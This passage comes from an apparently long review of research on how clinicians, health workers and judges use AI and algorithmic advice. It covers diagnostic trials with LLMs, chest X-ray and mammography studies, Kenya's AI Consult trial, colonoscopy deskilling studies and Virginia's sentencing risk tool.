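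Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the tool had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the share rose to 37.5%. A hypothetical example shows why the early decline was hard to see. Suppose a physician judges 75% of recordings correctly without help, and that the physician's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. The physician would disagree with a 90% accurate tool on about 3 recordings in 10, and with a 60% accurate tool on about 4.5 in 10. To notice the decline, the physician would have to count the disagreements and then work out whether the extra ones came from the tool's mistakes or their own.

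Many participants seem to have blamed themselves. Half of the participants answered before seeing each recommendation, and these unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate over the experiment. But their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the tool did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the tool's advertised accuracy of 96% made participants doubt their own hearing.

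The exact numbers may not generalise to other clinicians or tools. Of the participants, 37.5% were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. The analysis found no effect of experience, but a sample this small could easily miss one. The tool also failed much faster and more completely than most real ones would. In the last ten cases, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra warning sign, so they cannot tell whether the mismatch or the bad advice lowered accuracy more.

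### Does judging first help?

A common proposal is to make clinicians record their own judgment before they see the tool's, an example of what psychologists call cognitive forcing. The idea is that clinicians who have already examined the evidence will treat the advice as more evidence instead of starting from the tool's answer.

Schlicker and colleagues expected participants to do better if they judged each case before seeing the recommendation, but they did not. In the last ten cases, participants who judged first scored 52%, while those who saw the recommendation first scored 65%. With only 24 people in each group, the gap may be partly due to chance, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The result does mean that many people who had already written down the right answer changed it to the wrong one.

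With an LLM, whether physicians saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own made little difference to their overall scores either. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025, *From Tool to Teammate*) asked 70 US physicians to diagnose vignettes with a customised version of GPT-4, which compared its own assessment with the physician's and commented on both. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the score closest to an actual decision, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

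Everett and colleagues also noticed an unexpected weakness in having physicians judge a case before consulting the LLM. Physicians in that group pasted their answers into the LLM along with the case. Although the model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, the transcripts suggested that its analysis was biased towards them, which would make it much less useful as a second opinion.

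*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic failure as cognitive biases do, and that attempts to correct the biases alone have had inconsistent results. Asking clinicians to think harder may therefore help little. For example, a doctor who cannot tell a murmur from a normal heartbeat will gain nothing from guessing before the tool gives its answer. Judging first might still help clinicians keep their skills, but these experiments were too short to measure that.

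### Good advice that goes unused

Clinicians often reject AI advice that would have corrected them, so an accurate tool does not necessarily make them accurate. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) asked five US cardiologists to report on 200 heart ultrasound scans. An expert panel had decided that half of the patients had severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. The AI tool flagged all 100 of them, along with 18 of the 100 others.

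The five cardiologists identified 79.4% of the severe cases without the tool and 83.8% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They finished about a quarter faster with the tool. None of them consistently accepted its advice, and their remaining mistakes occurred where they disagreed with it. The research team had developed the tool, so they had reason to hope for a better result.

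*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that helps to explain why accurate advice can have so little effect. In it, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw some X-rays alone, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI model's probabilities, and some with both. The model was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but did not use clinical histories. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

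Measured against that standard, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When shown its predictions, the radiologists moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the model's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical histories reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the model lacked. A statistical combination of their unaided estimates and the model's would have been more accurate than either alone.

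Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a very low probability that a condition was present, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. A person who combined evidence correctly would not lose accuracy on average by seeing more of it, because they could always ignore the additional evidence.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes, which are easiest to explain with odds. The odds of a disease are the chance that a patient has it divided by the chance that they do not, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. New evidence multiplies the odds. If 10% of patients have a lung disease, and a radiologist sees a shadow that is five times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, the patient's odds rise to 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%.

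Suppose the AI also reports a finding that would multiply the odds by five. If its finding is independent of the radiologist's, the odds rise again to 25 to 9, or 74%. Independence here means that seeing one finding does not make the other more likely among patients with the disease, or among patients without it. But if the AI has detected the same shadow the radiologist saw, its report adds nothing and the correct probability is still 36%.

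The radiologists in the experiment behaved as though the AI's evidence were independent of their own, even though both came largely from the same X-ray. They also gave the AI's evidence too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologist's final estimate with this equation:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's multiplier) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. A weight of 0.26 reduces a multiplier of 5 to about 1.5.

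In the example, a radiologist who gave full weight to their own reading and 0.26 to the AI's would arrive at about 46%. That is much too low if the AI has found something new (the answer should be 74%) and too high if it has found the same shadow as the radiologist (36%). The same weighting can therefore lead the radiologist to adjust too little or too much.

Overlapping evidence can even lead radiologists to change their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of this disease and the AI's estimate is 30%. Because only 10% of patients have the disease, 30% looks like evidence in favour of it, and a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will go above 50%. But if both estimates are based on the same image, the AI's lower figure is more likely to be a reason to go below 50%. The radiologists made this kind of mistake when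 the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%. They tended to raise their estimates where the best use of the evidence would have lowered them.

Underweighting the AI would do much less harm by itself. A radiologist who gave the AI too little weight but allowed for the overlap would adjust in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI would still help a little. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not be enough, because a radiologist who gave it full weight and still ignored the overlap would reach 74% when the right answer was 36%.

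### Giving each case to one or the other

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, either a radiologist or the AI should handle most cases alone. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it was more accurate alone than a radiologist who had seen its prediction, and it used none of the radiologist's time. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. They also took about 4% longer when they saw it.

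The best way to divide cases among the AI, radiologists, and radiologists using the AI depends on how bad it is to miss a disease. The researchers worked this out for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient. If a missed case costs society less than $100, the AI should decide nearly all cases. If a missed case costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half, mostly without the AI's help. An ideal decision-maker who combined the evidence correctly should work with the AI on many more cases.

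This result is strong evidence against the assumption that a person with a tool must do better than either alone, but several things could change the recommendation. The study measured accuracy against expert opinion because many chest conditions have no definitive test, although the findings held up under other versions of this standard. The radiologists had seen only fifty practice examples of the AI's output, and 48% of the radiologists improved with its help, so longer experience or better training might make assistance worthwhile. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they would receive only the uncertain ones.

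A hospital that adopted this division of labour would also have no radiologist checking the cases where the AI was confident, so it could miss a fault that caused confident mistakes. The participants listening to heart sounds were poor at noticing a failing tool, but they still rejected more than half of its recommendations at the end. The hospital would need another way to detect faults, such as having radiologists reread a random sample of cases.

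### AI alone and physicians with AI

The first well-known trial of this kind with an LLM, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 US physicians an hour to diagnose up to six vignettes. The median score was only slightly higher for physicians who could use GPT-4 (76%) than for those with only their usual resources (74%). GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt that the researchers had carefully refined. The physicians had to write their own prompts, and 29 of the 50 had previously used the chatbot less than once a month or never.

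Later trials found larger benefits. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) describes one in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five vignettes. Using GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who worked with the AI in either of two ways scored higher than the 75% that physicians scored with conventional resources. The paper gives the AI's own score as 87% in one place and 90% in another, but neither differed significantly from the scores of the physicians who used it.

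A wide gap reappeared when researchers used a newer model and harder cases. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 clinicians, three quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose complex kidney cases. They counted an answer as correct if the clinician's top three diagnoses included the right one.

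| | Correct diagnosis in the top three |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 37.2% |
| Clinicians with GPT-5's suggestion | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

The clinicians in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answer. In 178 responses, the clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The clinicians corrected 85 of these, just under half.

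Bentegeac and colleagues report that only 1 of 69 answers that were correct at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This result is hard to compare with the greater harm found in experiments with planted errors, because the 69 seem to be all the answers that were correct at first, and GPT-5 was probably right about most of those cases too. Perhaps very few clinicians who had the right answer then saw a wrong suggestion.

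The size of the benefit also depends on the comparison. Clinicians in the group without AI had no other resources to consult, though they would in practice. Before seeing any advice, the AI group was right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group that never received any. This difference could be chance, or some clinicians may have put less effort into a first answer because they knew help was coming. If they did, comparing each clinician's answers before and after the advice exaggerates the benefit.

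Training in AI may also matter. Bentegeac and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Qazi's team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which involved 60 physicians who had taken a course on AI. Those with an LLM scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one. That is a far larger gain than Goh and colleagues found, although the physicians and their working conditions also differed.

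Clinicians in these experiments often accept wrong advice and often reject right advice. Urging them to be more sceptical, or more trusting, would reduce one error but increase the other. They need a way to tell which recommendations to doubt, which may be why the case-by-case ratings in Qazi's second trial helped. Showing them the tool's own probability is not always enough. Dratsch suggested this as a safeguard, according to RSNA, but radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw the AI's probabilities and did worse when these were in the middle range.

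### What vignettes cannot show

Before a physician reads a vignette, someone has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to write down. An LLM's score on vignettes therefore measures how well it completes work that a clinician began. Bentegeac and colleagues caution that their cases, each built around a single diagnosis, cannot show whether an AI could replace clinicians. The simulated consultations in Spain were somewhat closer to practice because the doctors had to ask for the information, but the simulated patients could not have blood tests or scans.

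Researchers also choose how often the advice is wrong. Dratsch's team made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main set of mammograms, and Qazi's team put errors into half of the recommendations. An experiment with only a few dozen participants needs frequent errors to measure their effect. But the error rate determines whether a tool does more good than harm. Suppose correct advice raises accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. The tool would then help overall if fewer than a quarter of its recommendations were wrong, and do harm if more were. An experiment can estimate these two effects, but a hospital has to find out the error rate for its own patients.

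Those two effects may change when errors are rare, in ways that an hour with six cases is too short to show. A clinician may stop checking after seeing hundreds of correct recommendations, especially when tired or rushed. Clinicians may also learn where a tool tends to fail after using it for a year.

In vignette studies, physicians assess case descriptions instead of treating patients, and their answers are final. In a hospital, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may order a test that contradicts it, discuss the patient with a colleague, or see the next morning that the treatment is not working. Vignette studies cannot measure how many mistakes doctors would catch in these ways, or how many patients would be harmed first.

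## What changes when AI advice enters working clinics?

Penda Health runs private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients on their own. In 2025, Penda gave some officers AI Consult, a tool that sends their notes to OpenAI's LLM GPT-4o each time they finish part of the record. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the officer may open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

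NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case where the tool helped. A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, and clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients benefit overall. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of family physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, then decided whether treatment had failed. Treatment counted as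 a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. But when the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial does not establish that the tool prevented any failures.

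### How the adjusted result can reverse the raw one

The researchers randomised officers, not patients, and the officers in the two groups did not see equal numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics where most patients happened to see an officer with the tool, the raw totals will make the tool look worse than it is. Invented figures for two clinics show how:

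| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts treatment failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients treated with it attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Something like this probably happened in Kenya, since the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. Differences between officers may also have contributed.

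The adjusted result is the better guide because it comes closer to comparing similar groups, but it still rests on only 196 failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a much larger effect, a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

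A count of failures within two weeks may also miss some of the benefit. If Njeri had diagnosed a cold and sent the boy home, his fever might well have cleared up, and nobody would have recorded a failure.

The tool's effect on the officers' notes was much clearer. The panel reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 70% higher when the officer had the tool. Specific decisions changed less. Officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high temperature, versus 79% for other officers, and there was no clear difference in how often the two groups diagnosed or treated high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the LLM cost about 4 cents per patient to run.

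### Why officers left red alerts unresolved

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' response justified only 28.4% of the time.

Some good advice probably did go to waste, but advice can be safe and appropriate without being worth the time it takes. Njeri told NPR that the tool's recommendations were seldom wrong but that she found them helpful only about half the time, and that her team may see five or six patients an hour. The panel also worked from the records, while the officers saw the patients in person.

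An earlier study at Penda suggests that managers can change how officers respond. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool between January and April 2025. For clinicians without it, the tool still ran in the background but its alerts were hidden. In the first month, the share of visits left with an unresolved red alert was almost as high among clinicians who could see the alerts as among those who could not, at about 35% to 40%. Penda then appointed enthusiastic clinicians to coach their colleagues and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

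The tool's apparent benefit grew as well. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records. In those from the first month, they found only 4% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In those from the next seven weeks, they found 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda had also been adjusting the alerts and fixing delays that made advice arrive too late to be useful.

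The 16% reduction is compatible with the trial's inconclusive result because the two studies measured different things. Korom and colleagues counted errors that physicians could identify from the notes. They also asked patients whether they felt better after eight days, and 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they did not, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered. Both studies therefore found better notes and no clear change in patients' health. OpenAI funded the earlier study and took part in the analysis. It had no role in designing or analysing the trial, but it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice.

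The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the group without the tool may have used it recently. Officers in the two groups shared clinics and could learn from each other. One clinician in the earlier study's survey reported that better notes were having "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

Patients' later visits are also an imperfect measure of care. Korom and colleagues found that patients whom physicians judged to have received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients who wanted an antibiotic and did not get one may have sought it elsewhere. If such patients return to the clinic instead, an officer who correctly withholds the drug may appear to have more treatment failures.

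### Better notes or better care?

A study in Nigeria shows how far a judgment based on notes can differ from one based on seeing the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 community health workers who saw 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano. For each patient, the worker wrote a plan, submitted it to an LLM for feedback and revised it. A physician at the clinic independently examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment. The physician later judged the worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which.

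In response to the LLM's feedback, the workers changed the tests they would order for 33% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the prescriptions for 54%. They reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases.

The physicians saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the share fell by about one percentage point after the feedback, a difference that could be chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed medicine (down 2.5 points from 38%) or needed instructions to the patient (down 2.2 points from 41%). But tests that the physicians considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

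Abaluck and colleagues then gave academic physicians the notes for 59 of these patients, whom the physicians had never met. The researchers had chosen patients for whom the clinic physician had seen serious potential harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans.

| Who judged the plans | Original plans with an error | Change after LLM feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the notes | 63% | 16 points lower |
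| Clinic physicians, who had examined the patients | 93% | 4 points lower (not significant) |

The academic physicians were much more impressed by the revisions than the clinic physicians were, although with only 59 patients some of the gap may be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted the workers to do more for these patients, and the academic physicians expected a larger health benefit from this than the clinic physicians did. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the clinic physicians, who had talked to the patients, may have doubted that they would keep up the treatment.

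More generally, ratings based on notes can miss problems that the notes don't record. An LLM that reads a health worker's notes can point out a missing test or a drug that does not fit the diagnosis, and a reviewer reading the same notes will look for the same things and reward the correction. If the worker never asked about an important symptom, neither can detect it, and the revised plan may be a more coherent response to the wrong problem. In the Kenyan study by Korom and colleagues, LLMs that rated the records found a larger reduction in treatment errors than physicians did (22% with GPT-4.1, against 13%). Perhaps the clinicians had learned to write notes that LLMs rate highly.

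The clinic physicians in Kano also made mistakes. Abaluck and colleagues offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The physicians had not ordered tests for most of the patients who turned out to have signs of anaemia or a urinary infection. Agreement with these physicians is therefore a useful way to assess a plan, but it doesn't prove the plan was right.

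The laboratory results, which do not depend on anyone's opinion, were no more favourable to the LLM. After its feedback, the workers' plans included 27 more tests for anaemia, of which one would have been positive. That yield is under 4%, whereas about 11% of the patients in the anaemia analysis had an abnormal result. The plans also included 15 more tests for urinary infection, of which one would have been positive. The workers dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative, so the feedback avoided some unnecessary testing. In the remaining case, the LLM had advised the worker to confirm that the malaria test was positive before giving treatment, but the worker removed the test and kept the drug.

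### Choosing which advice to follow

The health workers might still have benefited if they had been good at recognising the better suggestions. Abaluck and colleagues used another LLM, GPT-5, to sort the advice by whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the clinic physician's. The advising LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest would have done neither.

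Workers followed about 37% of the suggestions that would have brought them closer to agreeing with the physician and 34% of those that would have taken them further away, so they did little to filter the advice. This fits the results of the experiments with planted errors, but here the LLM made the mistakes itself and the patients were real.

Telling the workers to follow more of the advice would have had mixed effects. Of the suggestions about laboratory tests, 53% led away from the physician's plan and 40% led towards it. General advice to the patient, such as when to come back, led towards the physician's plan more than twice as often as away from it. A clinic might therefore benefit from limiting the kinds of suggestions its tool makes.

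Better information would have helped only a little. When the researchers reran the LLM with the physician's description of the patient instead of the worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

The study cannot show what would have happened to patients, because nobody acted on the workers' plans. The workers knew this, and they faced no pressure from patients to prescribe. They said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, so many cases were harder than those they usually handle alone. In Kenya, officers used the advice to treat patients, and the fall in antibiotic spending shows that at least some of their practice changed.

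### Saving time

AI can also change how long each visit takes. In the study by Korom and colleagues, clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, versus 13.0 for those without it, apparently because they stopped to deal with its alerts. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

An LLM that questions patients before they see the doctor can have the opposite effect. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use such a chatbot or go straight to a specialist. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests, which specialists read in about 15 seconds. Consultations averaged 4.4 minutes for patients who went straight to the specialist and 3.1 minutes for those who first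 used the chatbot without staff help. These chatbot users also found it easier to communicate with the doctor.

Tao and colleagues checked whether the specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. They could not distinguish notes that specialists wrote after reading a report from notes written without one, and took this as strong evidence that the specialists were still thinking for themselves. The evidence is weaker than that, because the chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in two thirds of the cases checked, and in most of the others the specialist had left the diagnosis blank. If the chatbot usually suggests what the specialist would have decided anyway, a specialist who copies it will write much the same notes as one who does not. The trial shows that the chatbot saved specialists time, but it does not show how they would respond when the chatbot was wrong.

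### Changing how many radiologists read a scan

In the largest of these trials, an AI tool determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, the tool first scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The radiologists also used the tool to help detect cancers.

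Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and that they found 29% more cancers. Specificity was 98.5% both with and without AI. A radiologist still read every scan, whereas the chest X-ray experiment pointed to a division of labour in which AI would decide some cases alone.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. They can include cancers the radiologist missed and cancers that grew quickly after the scan. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher than the standard rate, and they narrowly succeeded, since the top of the confidence interval was just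 below 1.20. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% goes too far, because a difference of this size could easily be chance.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, counting interval cancers as the ones that screening missed. The published rates imply that AI helped radiologists find nearly 80 more cancers at screening (about 340, compared with 260 without it), but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82, compared with 93).

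Most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening round. Finding some of them two years earlier may have made treatment easier or saved a life. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Sensitivity rises with every extra cancer found, including harmless ones, so a higher figure does not show which of these outcomes occurred. Longer follow-up would help to show this.

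Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that AI can take over part of clinicians' work without making the results worse. Radiologists in the Swedish trial may sometimes have accepted wrong suggestions, as in the mammogram experiment, but the trial's results include any cancers they missed because of this, with the tool making mistakes at its real rate. The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans and how much from the help with detection, because women in the AI group received both.

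### Do clinicians lose skill?

A clinician who uses a tool for months may become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined this at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool to point out possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. After late 2021, the date of the examination determined whether the endoscopist used the tool (American College of Gastroenterology, 2025). The researchers could therefore compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

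Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the tool arrived and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the tool caused the drop, endoscopists were missing adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so differences in the patients or the time of year could explain some of the drop.

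A Norwegian study later looked for the same effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

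| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced endoscopists improved with AI. After they stopped using it, neither group differed significantly from its own starting point. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI when their unassisted work was measured, while the Polish endoscopists still used it on other days. They suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. An endoscopist who usually has a tool to mark polyps may search less actively on a day without it, then return to old habits once it is permanently removed. They cite an earlier experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when AI marked polyps.

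The Norwegian results have other possible explanations. The experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The study did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the Polish endoscopists may have been missing mostly small adenomas. The inexperienced endoscopists gained about 17 months of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

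For trainees, it may matter more whether they learn properly in the first place. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better without AI assistance than those who had trained without it. The study included only six endoscopists, so a difference in talent could also explain the result.

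The Kenyan clinicians also seemed to learn from their tool. Korom and colleagues found that, among clinicians who could see the alerts, the share of visits in which the tool's first response to any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%. Among those who could not see them, it stayed between 45% and 50%. The clinicians who saw alerts were avoiding some problems before the tool could flag them. But the tool assesses only what clinicians write down, and their notes also grew longer during the study. Some clinicians may have become better at examining patients, while others may only have learned which details to record.

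## What do judges do with risk scores?

A clinician who doubts an alert can often examine the patient again, but a judge cannot check a risk score this way because it concerns what the defendant might do in the future. The judge also tends to see very little of the tool, usually a category or a recommendation without a probability.

The makers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) used about 750,000 past observations to set the points for its nine factors, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). The total ranks a defendant against others but does not determine what a court should do. Officials usually decide separately which recommendation, such as release or cash bail, to attach to each range of scores.

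Virginia developed its sentencing tool in response to a shortage of prison beds. In 1994 the state abolished parole, lengthened sentences for violent crime, and, to make room, set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The state's sentencing commission built the tool to help meet that goal. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines how judges used it. According to their 2019 working paper, the commission took a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders and looked for recorded facts associated with a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison add only nine. The commission then chose a cutoff meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter of defendants.

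Since July 2002, a prosecutor or probation officer has filled in the worksheets for people convicted of a drug offence, theft or fraud who have no violent record and for whom the sentencing guidelines call for jail or prison. The cover page shows the guidelines' recommended sentence range. Below it is a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the prosecutor or officer ticks if the score is under the cutoff. Alternative punishment, or diversion, means probation or another sentence outside custody, or a shorter jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison. A judge has to turn to the inner pages to see the score, and they don't give a probability of reoffending.

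Virginia judges can disregard the ticked box and impose the usual jail term without a written explanation. They must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but the tick only adds diversion to the sentences that count as within them. Garrett and Monahan note in *Judging Risk* that states have made such instruments advisory, which leaves their effect largely to the judge.

### Just above and just below the cutoff

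To test whether judges use the tool, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for a ticked box. Comparing everyone with a ticked box to everyone without one would be misleading, because people with low scores have shorter records and would receive lighter sentences anyway. Two people one point apart should be much alike, but only one has a ticked box, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff is probably due to the tick. The method would fail if officials had adjusted the scores to get the result they wanted. The researchers found no sign of this, since age, race, criminal record and the guideline sentence did not jump at the cutoff.

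Defendants just below the cutoff were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were roughly a fifth shorter. In the article's 2023 appendix, the difference in sentence length is 1.75 months, with a margin of error of about a month and a half either way. The average sentence was 10.7 months.

So the tick influenced sentences but was far from decisive. Judges diverted 44% of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion and 16% of those it did not. Some of these overrides were the prosecutor's decision, approved by the judge. Most convictions in Virginia follow a guilty plea, often with a sentence that the prosecutor has already negotiated, and the worksheets are available during the bargaining.

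### The same number of prisoners

To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants before and after July 2002, using the change among ineligible defendants to account for general trends. They detected no change in how many eligible defendants went into custody or for how long. This is surprising because the tool's only official use was to recommend leniency. If judges spared some people because of a tick and the total stayed the same, they must have been harsher to others. Apparently they read an unticked box as a warning, which the commission had not intended. The working paper estimates that sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

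The researchers detected no reduction in crime when prison places moved from low-risk to high-risk people, although such a shift should reduce crime even if the number of prisoners stays the same. In the appendix, they estimate that new felony convictions within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 1.9). A large improvement in public safety is therefore very unlikely.

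People just above the cutoff went into custody more often than people just below it, and were eight percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and six points less likely within seven. This comparison does not support one possible explanation, that prison cancelled the benefit of locking up the high-risk group by making them more likely to offend later.

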